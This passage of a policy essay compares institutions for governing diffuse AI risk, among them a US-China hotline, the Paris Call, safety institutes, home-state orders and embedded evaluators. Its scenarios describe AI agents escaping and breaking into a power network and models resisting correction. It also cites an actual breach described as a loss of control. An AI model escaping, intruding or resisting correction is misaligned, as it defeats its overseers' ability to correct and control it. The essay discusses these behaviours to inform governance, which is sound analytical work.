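The new channel is modeled on the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after messages between their leaders took hours to arrive during the Cuban missile crisis. A hotline helps when something has happened, one government knows more about it than the other, and a misunderstanding could be dangerous. If an American AI agent escaped and broke into a Chinese power company's network, for example, a quick call could stop Beijing from treating the intrusion as an attack.

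The channel isn't ready even for that. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) observed that no public document specified who would staff it, what would count as an incident or what either side should do after an alert. Officials can fix these gaps, but that wouldn't help with gradual harm. In the test case, loan officers overrule the models a little less often in the fourth year than in the third. Neither home state would have the figures showing this, and neither would send an urgent message about it if it did.

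To cover trends, the two governments would have to exchange information on fixed dates, whether or not anything had gone wrong. The United States and Russia did this under the New START arms control treaty, exchanging figures on their missiles, bombers and warheads every six months from 2011 until Russia suspended its participation in 2023. Neither side had to accuse the other of anything to get the figures, which would have shown a slow build-up.

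An AI version could cover research inside AI developers. The two governments could exchange the figures a standard-setting body might require, such as how many experiments models choose without a person's approval. Checking these figures would be harder than checking missiles, because satellites can photograph a missile silo but not a model's role in a research team.

More awkwardly, the figures might speed up the race. If Washington learned that Chinese developers had automated more of their research than American ones had, it might well tell American companies to hurry. Kyle Chan of Brookings thinks cooperation could start with technical information that reveals nothing sensitive, according to EconoTimes. The two sides could share their methods for measuring automation but not the results. That would be a modest start, but both governments would at least be tracking the same measure when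 they had reason to worry. They would still learn nothing about how ministries in other countries award contracts unless those countries were included.

### The Paris Call

The most prominent coalition formed on 9 November 2026, when President Emmanuel Macron gathered about fifty participants in Paris and by video. They included leaders from Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone, as well as Bessent and executives from seven companies. They issued a declaration, the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026). OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI signed it, according to *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). dpa-AFX reported that by 23 November, Macron counted 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders among the signatories.

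ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) reports that developers committed to disclose their models' known risks, let qualified outsiders evaluate the models and build in ways to shut them down. Under the same commitments, governments, developers and researchers will work on a common framework for evaluations, covering misuse and loss of control, and put non-sensitive results in a public repository. They will also improve early warnings and reporting of serious incidents.

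Most of this would help with another break-in but do little about slow dependence. Two promises by governments are more interesting. First, they promise to clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including harm that crosses borders. Lawmakers could use this to make companies share liability for damage that no single company caused, though the declaration doesn't oblige them to. Second, governments promise to open confidential channels for whistleblowers to report systemic risks. A researcher who noticed that colleagues no longer understood their own experiments could report this without waiting for an accident. Such channels could work well for diffuse risk inside developers, where only a few hundred people may be in a position to notice it.

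The French group CeSIA complained that the Call lacks enforcement. The Élysée's announcement gave neither a timetable nor penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026), and Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed that countries could supervise models in different ways. Macron has since suggested a penalty, arguing in a video message to the Bridgetown summit that companies should have to accept the Call's principles before they can sell in a market. The idea has some promise, but a principle such as transparency is too vague for a customs officer or a regulator to apply unless somebody turns it into a test that a company can fail.

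### The summits' record

Governments have made similar promises at AI summits since 2023. At the first summit, held at Bletchley Park in Britain, 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China, acknowledged that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm. Agreement on wording then became harder. In Paris in February 2025, 58 countries signed a declaration, but the United States and Britain refused (The Brussels Times, *58 countries, excluding the United States, agree on open, ethical AI*, 2025). India hosted the next summit in February 2026.

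The easiest pledge to check was made at the Seoul summit of May 2024. Sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the Paris summit, stating which risks they would consider intolerable and what they would do if a model came close to posing them. Four more companies signed later. In 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with published frameworks. That August, sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul promises by releasing a model weeks before the details of its safety tests. So the summits changed what companies publish, but mostly at companies that already took an interest in safety, and nobody could penalise the rest.

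Each host's choice of theme also severely limits a summit's agenda. Britain chose safety, France put more weight on investment and India on the benefits for development. The calendar is also crowded. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes about six weeks in 2026 in which the G7 met AI executives at Évian, the UN held its Dialogue in Geneva and China prepared its own conference in Shanghai. Summits, like the Security Council, do not require anyone to compare one year's figures with the previous year's.

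### The network of safety institutes

The summits' most lasting result may be the network of national AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that test models. Britain now runs the network, and The Korea Times lists Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea as participants. The founding members included the United States but not China. The institutes have run joint tests, including tests of how well models' safeguards work in languages other than English. The Paris Call includes a request that its signatories build on the network's work.

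The institutes have permanent technical staff, which the Security Council and the summits lack, and they can return to a subject every year. They mostly can't compel anyone, so a developer usually lets an institute test a model because it finds the results useful or wants to stay on good terms with a government.

The institutes also usually study the model, whereas the test case depends on the people using it. This would be fairly easy to change. The institutes could develop a common version of the planted-error test for banks and ministries and try it in ten countries at once, without any developer's agreement. The trial would be cheap and would produce some of the evidence that the UN's panel found missing.

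### China's alternative

China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, probably to be based in Shanghai. It presented the organisation as a way to coordinate rules and standards and to give developing countries better access to AI. At its Shanghai conference in July 2026, China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly in the Global South, according to Asia Times (2026).

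An organisation with such members could reach many of the sixty countries in the test case that the Paris Call doesn't reach. It would also include the home state of DeepSeek and other Chinese developers. Whether it could act against them depends on its voting rule, which remains unclear. China asked for consensus in the Security Council, and if it got the same rule in Shanghai, it could block any inquiry into its own companies. Many members would probably also want AI sooner, as they do in the General Assembly. China also says the UN should have the central role in governing AI, so it may want to give a separate body less authority.

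### Making market access conditional

Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr have proposed a coalition with more power than any of these. According to PYMNTS's summary of their plan, the EU, India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil and South Africa would use their combined markets to impose common conditions on developers. To sell there, a company would have to let outsiders test each model before release and accept independent audits. The members would also share testing facilities and an incident-reporting system, and agree on limits for frontier development around the summit due in Geneva in June 2027.

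The plan's strength depends on how much developers earn in these markets. Google's parent company, Alphabet, is a rough guide. It made about half of its 2024 revenue outside the United States, and the six markets produce about half of the world's output outside the United States and China. If an American AI developer's sales followed the same pattern, the coalition would account for about a quarter of its revenue, though this estimate could easily be off by ten percentage points in either direction. A quarter of OpenAI's 2025 revenue was a little over $3 billion, roughly eight times the largest fine the European Commission could have based on that year's revenue.

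Whether that is enough depends on what the coalition asks for. Testing and audits might cost a developer some millions of dollars and take a few weeks, so refusing them would be foolish. But a developer that believed a limit on automated research would make it lose the lead might give up a quarter of its sales rather than comply, particularly if investors were covering its losses in the hope that it would win. The coalition could therefore find out what developers were doing much more easily than it could stop them.

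Chinese developers would be harder to reach this way. Several publish their models for anyone to download, so they may earn little in these markets and have little to lose. The coalition would have to place the duty on buyers instead, by forbidding banks and ministries to use a model that hasn't passed an audit.

Washington would probably retaliate. Canada dropped a tax on digital companies in June 2025, two days after Trump broke off trade talks over it. Six markets acting together would be harder to intimidate than Canada, but Japan and South Korea rely on American troops for their defence, and each member would be tempted to make a separate deal. According to VOA, Trump said in Shenzhen that he opposes "any form of globalist regulation", and he would be unlikely to accept audits at the request of the EU and India.

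### What a small group gives up

The main advantage of a small group is speed. Macron's coalition produced a signed text in a one-day meeting, while the UN's proposed framework is unlikely to exist before late 2027. Speed matters most if AI research is close to being automated. If AI develops more slowly, over a decade, the handover to AI would continue in the banks and ministries of the countries left out. A UN advisory body found in 2024 that 118 countries belonged to none of seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN. Those countries would have to live with rules written by others, and some would suspect that the rules protected rich countries' companies from cheaper competitors.

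The ozone treaties suggest that a coalition can outgrow this problem. Ozone damage was also a diffuse harm, caused by millions of refrigerators and spray cans. According to the Korea Times, the Vienna Convention of 1985 established only common definitions and a forum for comparing data, with no limits. Seven weeks later, researchers published the discovery of the ozone hole, and in 1987 the Montreal Protocol set binding limits. About two dozen countries signed the protocol at first. It restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and from 1990 a fund helped poorer members pay for the change. China and India soon joined, and today every UN member belongs. A two-thirds majority can tighten existing limits for all members.

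The ozone agreements succeeded in large part because governments could count tonnes of a few chemicals, manufacturers were developing substitutes, and the ozone hole gave the public something to look at. Diffuse AI risk may never produce anything as visible. But the order of events is still worth copying. Governments had agreed on definitions and a forum before the alarming evidence arrived, so they could respond to it quickly.

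### The test case between two states and among twenty-five

Suppose the two home states are the United States and China, and the channel works as they announced it. They don't use it for the first ten years, because no incident occurs. At the dialogue every November, the two sides discuss weapons and hackers. Either could raise the handover of decisions to AI, but neither has much reason to, since other governments' growing dependence on its models brings it revenue and influence.

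Suppose also that 25 of the 60 countries form a coalition in the second year and make audits a condition of sale. The five developers object but comply. By the fourth year, the auditors know how lending tools present their recommendations, and the members' supervisors know how many errors the loan officers catch. The coalition can correct both within its borders. Some governments in the other 35 countries read the published audits and copy the rules, while the rest change nothing.

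In the sixth year, the auditors report that the developers' models have started choosing their own experiments. The coalition demands a limit. The developers' lawyers calculate what a quarter of their sales is worth, and the developers offer more transparency instead. Most members accept because their banks want the next model. But both home states now have the auditors' figures, which show, without either government having to reveal anything to the other, that developers in both countries are automating their research at about the same pace. The two governments can now discuss this at the November dialogue, as well as weapons.

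The channel would matter most in the eleventh year, when the models begin to resist correction. Each government would be afraid to shut down its own developers' models while the other country's models kept running. A direct line would let them agree on a time to shut the models down together. This would be much safer if they had worked out during the quiet years how each would check that the other had complied.

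## Home governments and the developers' own commitments

If developers' models ever have to be stopped, the developers' home states will have to stop them, whichever international body makes the request. Some people conclude that governments should leave authority over developers with those states. The United States defended a version of this view in the Security Council, and there are arguments for it besides its benefit to American companies.

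### The case for home states

A home state has courts, police and control over the buildings that house a developer's staff and chips. It can demand documents, close a data centre or arrest an executive without asking another government. Its legislature can take up almost any subject, so it can respond to a gradual change in bank lending without first showing that the change threatens world peace.

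Voters can remove an elected government that regulates badly, and its successor can repeal the law. Changing a treaty takes the consent of other parties, which makes an early mistake harder to correct. Countries that try different rules will probably learn more than countries that all apply the same untested rules. Defenders of national authority also worry about who would share control of an international body. Many UN members don't hold free elections, and a body strong enough to stop any developer in the world would be worth capturing.

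People abroad also bear the risk, but they can't vote in American elections. This may not matter much for the worst outcomes, since an AI system that nobody could stop would threaten Americans as much as Kenyans. It matters more for dependence, because American voters have little reason to object when foreign treasuries come to rely on American models. The argument from elections also fails for China, the other main home state, because its leaders don't face competitive elections.

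### The order of 12 June 2026

A home government can restrict a model within days of its release. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5, the US government ordered the company to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5. The order applied inside and outside the United States, including to Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Tech Policy Press reported that Anthropic disabled both models for everyone because it couldn't reliably screen users by nationality. The models stayed offline until the Commerce Department withdrew the order on 30 June, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

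The order gave no specific reason. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards against hacking. It reviewed a demonstration and found that the technique had turned up a few minor, previously known software flaws, which other public models could also find. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the problem down, but the government hadn't published any evidence that outsiders could check.

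The legal basis was also shaky. The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company, in confidence, that it needs a licence to export something. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* questions whether anything was exported. Users receive answers to their prompts but never see the model's weights or code, and the department has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The department also cited a regulation on military intelligence users from certain countries, including Russia and China, yet applied the order to nearly everyone who was neither an American citizen nor a lawful resident. Its best reply is probably that foreign rivals can copy a model's abilities by asking it a huge number of questions and training their own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese developers of doing this.

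No court examined the order before it took effect, and a quick review afterwards was unlikely. The export control statute exempts the department's decisions from the law under which judges usually review federal agencies, so a challenger has to argue that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution. Legion LegalTech, a customer that had built its platform on Fable, tried this on 23 June, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). A week later the department withdrew the controls anyway. Judges also tend to defer to the government on national security. In September a federal appeals court rejected Anthropic's challenge to a separate Pentagon decision against the company, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

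Negotiation ended the suspension. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited a new evaluation of the "diversion risks" when he lifted the controls, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the government had meanwhile asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

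Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in a statute and based on technical facts. The law professor Rozenshtein called the order it received a "standardless export letter". His criticism is fair, and it weakens the claim that home governments act accountably, at least when they act within hours. Foreign customers fared worst, because the order targeted them and they couldn't vote out the people who wrote it.

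The order worked because Anthropic runs its models on computers it controls. People can download many Chinese models, and no government can withdraw the copies they already have. Beijing could forbid a developer to publish the next version, but a foreign bank could keep using the old one indefinitely.

### Standing rules in Washington, California and Beijing

An emergency order doesn't help with a process that takes ten years, so the permanent rules matter more. The main federal text is Executive Order 14409, which doesn't make testing compulsory. An executive order can instruct federal agencies, but it can't create new duties for private companies unless Congress has already granted the president that power. Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued that the order should go further and require tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, according to Axios'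 *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. That same month the Commerce Department took Fable offline in an evening, so the American system seems very slow to pass a law but able to act very fast without one.

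The most specific American law is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026. The strictest duties fall on developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and have annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, report serious incidents to the state within 15 days, and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from models they use only internally. The law also protects employees who report dangers. The largest fine is $1 million per violation, about 0.008% of OpenAI's 2025 revenue.

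The duty to report on internal use is useful because a state office could learn something about automated research before a model goes on sale. But the law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The handover of decisions in the test case involves no such incident, so a developer could leave it out of every report even if it cost far more than $1 billion over ten years.

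California can also sue under its general laws. In November 2026 it sued OpenAI, and its attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face breach as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The state may lose this power, because President Trump ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, and Congress could override them.

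China's rules give officials more direct control. Under measures in force since August 2023, a company that offers the public a generative AI service capable of influencing opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. Inspectors can require the company to explain where its training data came from and how the system works, and can suspend the service if the company breaks the rules. The government can also act without an AI law. In November 2020, regulators halted the financial company Ant Group's public share offering two days before trading was due to begin.

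The Chinese measures mainly regulate what a model tells the public. One provision addresses dependence by requiring companies to take steps to stop children from relying too heavily on their services or becoming addicted, but nothing similar protects procurement officials. The measures exempt systems that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public in mainland China, so they do not cover models sold only abroad or most of developers' internal research.

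### The White House agreement

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with the leaders of six companies. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* lists them as Amodei, Elon Musk of xAI, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, OpenAI president Greg Brockman, and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia.

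Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of checks that the companies promised. Each company will monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, and bring in an independent outside auditor or evaluator. A committee of independent directors will receive all the reports and make sure problems get fixed. The companies will also meet regularly to agree on safety standards.

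Trump called the accord "morally binding" and suggested that about ten people might "watch over the whole enterprise", according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). The accord has no penalties and doesn't specify who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply. But the signatories accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the four steps into law. That could matter later, because a company will find it awkward to call a duty unworkable after promising to carry it out.

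The accord's wording is narrower than its title. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes a passage listing cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical threats and models that hack into systems. All of these concern what a company's own model might do. A developer could keep every promise in the accord even if thousands of banks stopped checking its model's recommendations.

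### Why no developer slows down alone

The accord does not address the pace of AI development, which Amodei had made the centre of the debate two weeks earlier. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that developers must improve their models more slowly, because AI was increasingly building its own successors and because a more capable group of agents behaving like those in the Hugging Face breach could do catastrophic damage. He feared that within six to twelve months such a group might be able to take over much of the internet.

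Amodei's plan had three steps. Each developer would let outside evaluators work inside the company. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step but not to slowing down unilaterally. Amodei presented coordination as a way to gain time without giving up commercial advantage or the American lead.

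A simple model with illustrative figures shows why a developer might want everyone to slow down and still refuse to go first. Suppose two equally strong developers compete for a market worth 100. They get 50 each if they move at the same speed, but if one slows alone, it gets 20 and its rival 80. Suppose also that the chance of a catastrophe that leaves both with nothing is 20 per cent if both race, 15 per cent if only one does and 5 per cent if neither does. Each developer can then expect 47.5 (50 × 0.95) if both slow, 40 (50 × 0.80) if both race and 17 (20 × 0.85) if it slows alone.

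| What one developer can expect | If its rival slows | If its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| If it slows | 47.5 | 17 |
| If it races | 68 | 40 |

Both developers do better if they both slow down than if they both race. But each does better by racing, whatever the other does. Racing raises a developer's payoff from 47.5 to 68 if the other slows down, and from 17 to 40 if the other races.

This treats a catastrophe as no worse than bankruptcy, and most people would count it as far worse. A developer that slows alongside its rival loses 20.5 and lowers the risk by ten percentage points, so slowing makes sense if it puts the additional harm of a catastrophe above 205. A developer that slows alone loses 23 and lowers the risk by only five points, so the harm would have to exceed 460. A developer that puts the harm between those figures will slow if it trusts its rival to do the same. The public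 statements of several company heads fit this middle range, which also explains why Amodei put evaluators first, since they would let each company check whether the others were keeping an agreement.

Amodei's rivals supported him in vague terms. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed on the need to pace frontier AI development and promised evaluators "employee-like access". Musk wrote "Dario is right", according to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. He later added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could hold back new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Holding back a product would do little to slow automated research, because a developer can use an unreleased model to build the next one.

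Responses from the two home states were less friendly. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump replied "whoever wins AI wins", while the Chinese newspaper Global Times described the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. China had some grounds for suspicion, since Amodei also wants to keep advanced chips from it, as The Indian Express noted in *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. The companies need government help even for an agreement among themselves, because American competition law can treat a pact between rivals to limit output as illegal. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination would be legally difficult.

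In November, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposing a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development, and a slower pace at the frontier. He still thinks a complete halt is neither feasible nor desirable. A legal speed limit would apply to all American companies, so it would remove much of their reason to race each other, but they would still fear Chinese competitors.

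A developer benefits when a bank can't manage without its model, because the bank becomes a reliable customer and the harm from its lost expertise falls mostly on other people. If the developer expects almost no harm to itself, it has no reason to want even a slowdown shared by all developers in how widely people use their products. The statements about pacing are therefore encouraging for the research half of the test case but are very weak evidence about the banks.

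### Safety frameworks and what rivals do

Several developers already publish safety frameworks that describe what they will do when a model becomes dangerous. Some of these explicitly address pressure from competitors. Under the April 2025 version of its framework, OpenAI may relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it won't meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm.

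A similar clause in Anthropic's October 2024 policy allowed the company to lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass a danger threshold without adequate ones, because Anthropic would then add little to the risk. In that case, the company promised to acknowledge how large the overall risk was and to press the US government to regulate.

Both clauses are reasonable for a company that would otherwise lose customers to a less careful rival. But if all five developers in the test case used one, none of them would still have the original safeguards. The clauses at least require companies to admit what they are doing, which an ordinary bank doesn't have to do when it stops training loan officers.

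A developer can also rewrite its framework. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define its fourth level of safeguards by the time a model reached the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that when the company released Claude Opus 4 with third-level protections in May 2025, it had set a general threshold for the fourth level but not the detailed warning signs it had promised. Anthropic replied that it had replaced the 2023 policy in October 2024. Companies should be able to correct rules they wrote before they understood the technology. But a government that relied on such a promise could not hold the company to the earlier version unless a law like California's required the company to follow whatever it had published.

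### Assessors inside the companies

Outside assessors could make these promises easier to check. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six employees of the evaluator METR office space, company hardware and about as much access as its own risk assessment teams have. METR can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly dispute without revealing what they cover. Other evaluators get less, and SecureBio, which studies biological risks, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

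Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the arrangement exists because publishing some of the evidence about safety would help criminals or competitors. Evaluators can look at that evidence and tell the public what they conclude. METR, a nonprofit that no government had appointed, had already shown that it would disagree with the company. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported its claim that the catastrophic risk from automated research was very low. This is the most relevant finding so far to the research half of the test case.

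OpenAI's programme, announced on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, is more restricted. It involves METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each with a defined task. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine human control. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) explains that Apollo can't publish what it learns in conversation with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI can also ask assessors to delay publication.

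Transluce has six weeks to carry out its pilot assessment at OpenAI. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access isn't "employee-like". OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report. The limit on publishing matters a great deal for diffuse risk, because a model that was taking over research might never be released.

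Critics compared OpenAI's new safety program with Altman's September promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher whom OpenAI had fired, accused the company of quietly retreating. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this work and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

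Amodei has long hoped for a "race to the top", in which rivals copy a company's good practices to attract staff and customers. The assessors are decent evidence for it, because OpenAI promised to follow Anthropic and then did so in part. But OpenAI's version was weaker, and neither company has to continue. The Apollo and Transluce pilots will end unless OpenAI agrees to more, and Anthropic could ask METR to leave. Either would be embarrassing but allowed, whereas a bank can't send away its government examiner. If Congress passed Amodei's proposed law, the AI companies couldn't send their assessors away either.

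### Whether the promises cover society-wide harm

The developers' commitments mostly cover harm that a company could trace to its own model. OpenAI's 2025 framework, for example, gives priority to dangers that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to repair. The slow handover in the test case is severe and, though not instantaneous, might be impossible to repair by the tenth year. But there is no agreed way to measure it. The framework does track AI's ability to improve itself, so it covers the developers' internal research.

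Anthropic has also addressed AI's wider effects on society, but mainly by asking governments to act. Its June proposals on economic disruption included wage insurance, capital accounts and a larger social safety net, Axios reported. These measures would help people who lose their jobs, but they wouldn't replace the trained officials a ministry had lost.

It would be unfair to expect one company to solve this. Anthropic can't decide how many loan officers a bank in another country employs, and few people would want it to. A developer could still take useful steps that aren't in the accord, such as publishing how many public authorities use its models for decisions, or designing a lending tool so that the loan officer has to decide first.

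### The test case under home-state authority

Suppose both home states have passed laws like California's by the second year, and all five developers have assessors on site. In the fourth year, loan officers hardly ever overrule the models, but the developers have nothing to report because there has been no incident. A home-state regulator could still ask how many banks and ministries depend on each model. But the regulator works for a government whose voters mostly live outside the countries where those banks and ministries are, and that government would see the figures as a sign of export success.

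In the sixth year the assessors notice, sooner than any diplomat would, that the models have begun to choose their own experiments. Their first report goes to the developer, which asks them to remove the exact share of experiments the models choose, calling it a trade secret. The public learns only that automation is "substantial" and that the assessors objected to the redaction. A home state that had adopted a speed limit could demand the figure and enforce the limit at once. If only one home state had adopted it, its developers would spend the next year telling legislators that the other country was getting ahead.

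In the test case, the models start to resist correction in the eleventh year, and each home state could order its developers to shut them down that evening. In June 2026 Anthropic's customers could fall back on older models, but here the order might have to cover every model that could run a ministry. The finance minister would learn about the order when everyone else did, and would have no right to be consulted and no court to appeal to.

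## One body or several: the institutions compared

No institution, existing or proposed, passes all four tests for diffuse AI risk. The table compares the seven candidates on these tests, and also shows whether each exists yet and whether it can act on a developer without going through a government.

| Candidate | Mandate | Enforcement power | Agenda constraint | Who can block it | Reaches developers directly? | Exists yet? |
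|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Security Council | Anything it calls a threat to peace | Binding orders to every state | Crises, and each president's choice of theme | Any of five permanent members | No | Yes |
| General Assembly, scientific panel and International Court of Justice | Very wide, though the panel can't study military AI | Recommendations and advisory opinions | Yearly reports, but most members want AI sooner | No single state | No | Yes |
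| Inspection agency | Training runs and chips, hardly any everyday use | Inspections and, in the draft treaty, switching off chips | Regular reports on what inspectors can count | The United States or China, in the draft treaty | Yes, at data centres | No |
| Standard-setting body | Whatever its members write standards for | Listing countries and restricting their trade | Yearly figures, but rare full evaluations | Any core member, if it works by consensus | No | No |
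| EU AI Office | Systemic risk from the most advanced models | Fines, inspections and removal from the EU market | Can open cases itself, but break-ins take up its time | No government, though EU judges can annul decisions | Yes | Yes |
| US–China channel and coalitions | Whatever the participants agree on | None yet, though some propose conditions on market access | Incidents, and each host's theme | Either state in the channel; in a coalition, members can opt out | Only through voluntary pledges | Partly |
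| Home governments and developers' promises | Almost anything on their own territory | Shutdown orders and fines, but no penalty for a broken promise | Emergencies, voters and fear of rivals | The home government itself | Yes | Yes |

### Who controls the strong powers

The General Assembly fits the common complaint that international bodies with wide mandates have weak powers, but the Security Council and home governments can take up nearly any subject and also give binding orders. However, the United States and China, as the main home states, can stop either from acting against their own developers. The EU's AI Office is the only existing international body that can compel a leading American or Chinese developer without its home state's consent, but its orders apply only in the EU, and mostly to one model at a time.

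Institutions with strong powers also tend not to use them until something goes wrong. The Security Council acted on Ebola but couldn't agree to ask for a report on climate change, and the US government took Fable 5 offline over a suspected flaw. The AI Office's best-known cases also began with break-ins, although the Office didn't have to wait for one, so habit and a shortage of staff probably matter as much as legal powers. Bodies that meet on a fixed calendar, such as the IAEA's Board, return to slow problems more reliably, but they depend on others to punish anyone.

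The United States and China can also block a lot without a formal veto. In 2018 Canada and France proposed an international panel on AI, but American opposition stopped it at the G7 the following year (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, 2020). The talks moved to the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, and led to the Global Partnership on AI. Klein and Patrick found that the partnership had not gained the authority its founders wanted (*Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence*, 2024).

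A government can also stop an institution from working by blocking appointments to it. The World Trade Organization (WTO), for example, can't hear appeals because the United States refused for years to approve new judges, whose appointment needs consensus. China can weaken other countries' rules by offering an alternative to Western AI. Klein and Patrick warn that strict Western conditions on access to AI could drive developing countries to Chinese suppliers. A country that failed certification could also turn to Chinese models, since many are free to download.

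### The case for a single body

One response is to give authority to a single institution. Cihon and colleagues treat centralisation as a matter of degree. World trade is highly centralised, because one organisation oversees most of its rules. Environmental policy is much less so, with hundreds of separate agreements.

A central body can influence decisions well outside its own field. Environmental negotiators, for example, have avoided trade restrictions for fear of a clash with the WTO. An AI body with similar standing might make development banks consider dependence on AI before they paid to automate another ministry.

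A central body should also find it easier to keep policies consistent. Members of the ozone treaty replaced ozone-destroying chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which are potent greenhouse gases, and did not agree to phase them down until 2016. AI policy could easily produce a similar conflict. The UN's proposed capacity-building fund might pay a ministry to adopt AI models while a standard-setting body gave its government a lower rating for relying on them. If one director ran both programmes, somebody would probably notice the conflict.

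Small countries would also save money. A foreign ministry with a handful of technology specialists can't follow a scientific panel, a yearly Dialogue, a series of summits and a network of safety institutes all at once. Many of the sixty governments in the test case would be in that position, and they would have to report how their officials use AI.

The main drawback is how long such a body takes to create. Cihon and colleagues compare two rounds of trade talks. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree to cut tariffs by 26 per cent. The round that began in 1986 had 125 parties and took 91 months to agree on a cut of 38 per cent. In the test case, 91 months of talks starting in the first year would finish in the eighth, after most of the handover had happened.

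A central body also has to choose between wide membership and strict rules. The negotiators of the 2015 Paris climate agreement included few legal obligations so that the American president could join without Senate approval, but the United States has since left twice. A bad central body may also be worse than none, because governments can cite it as a reason to reject proposals for a better one.

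Lobbying is a weaker objection to a single body than it seems. A single body gives companies one target, but Cihon and colleagues point out that a scattered system also favors powerful actors, because they can afford to send people to every meeting and smaller ones can't.

### The case for several

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho et al., 2023) identifies eight jobs that need doing and groups them into four possible institutions. A commission would assess the evidence, much as the UN's panel now does, but would have little research to work with, whereas the climate panel's assessment drew on 14,000 papers. A governance organisation would set standards and perhaps check compliance, though it might not keep up with the technology. A partnership with industry would give poorer countries access to advanced AI but could spread dangerous capabilities. A joint laboratory would do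 safety research but might draw researchers away from the developers, where they may be more useful.

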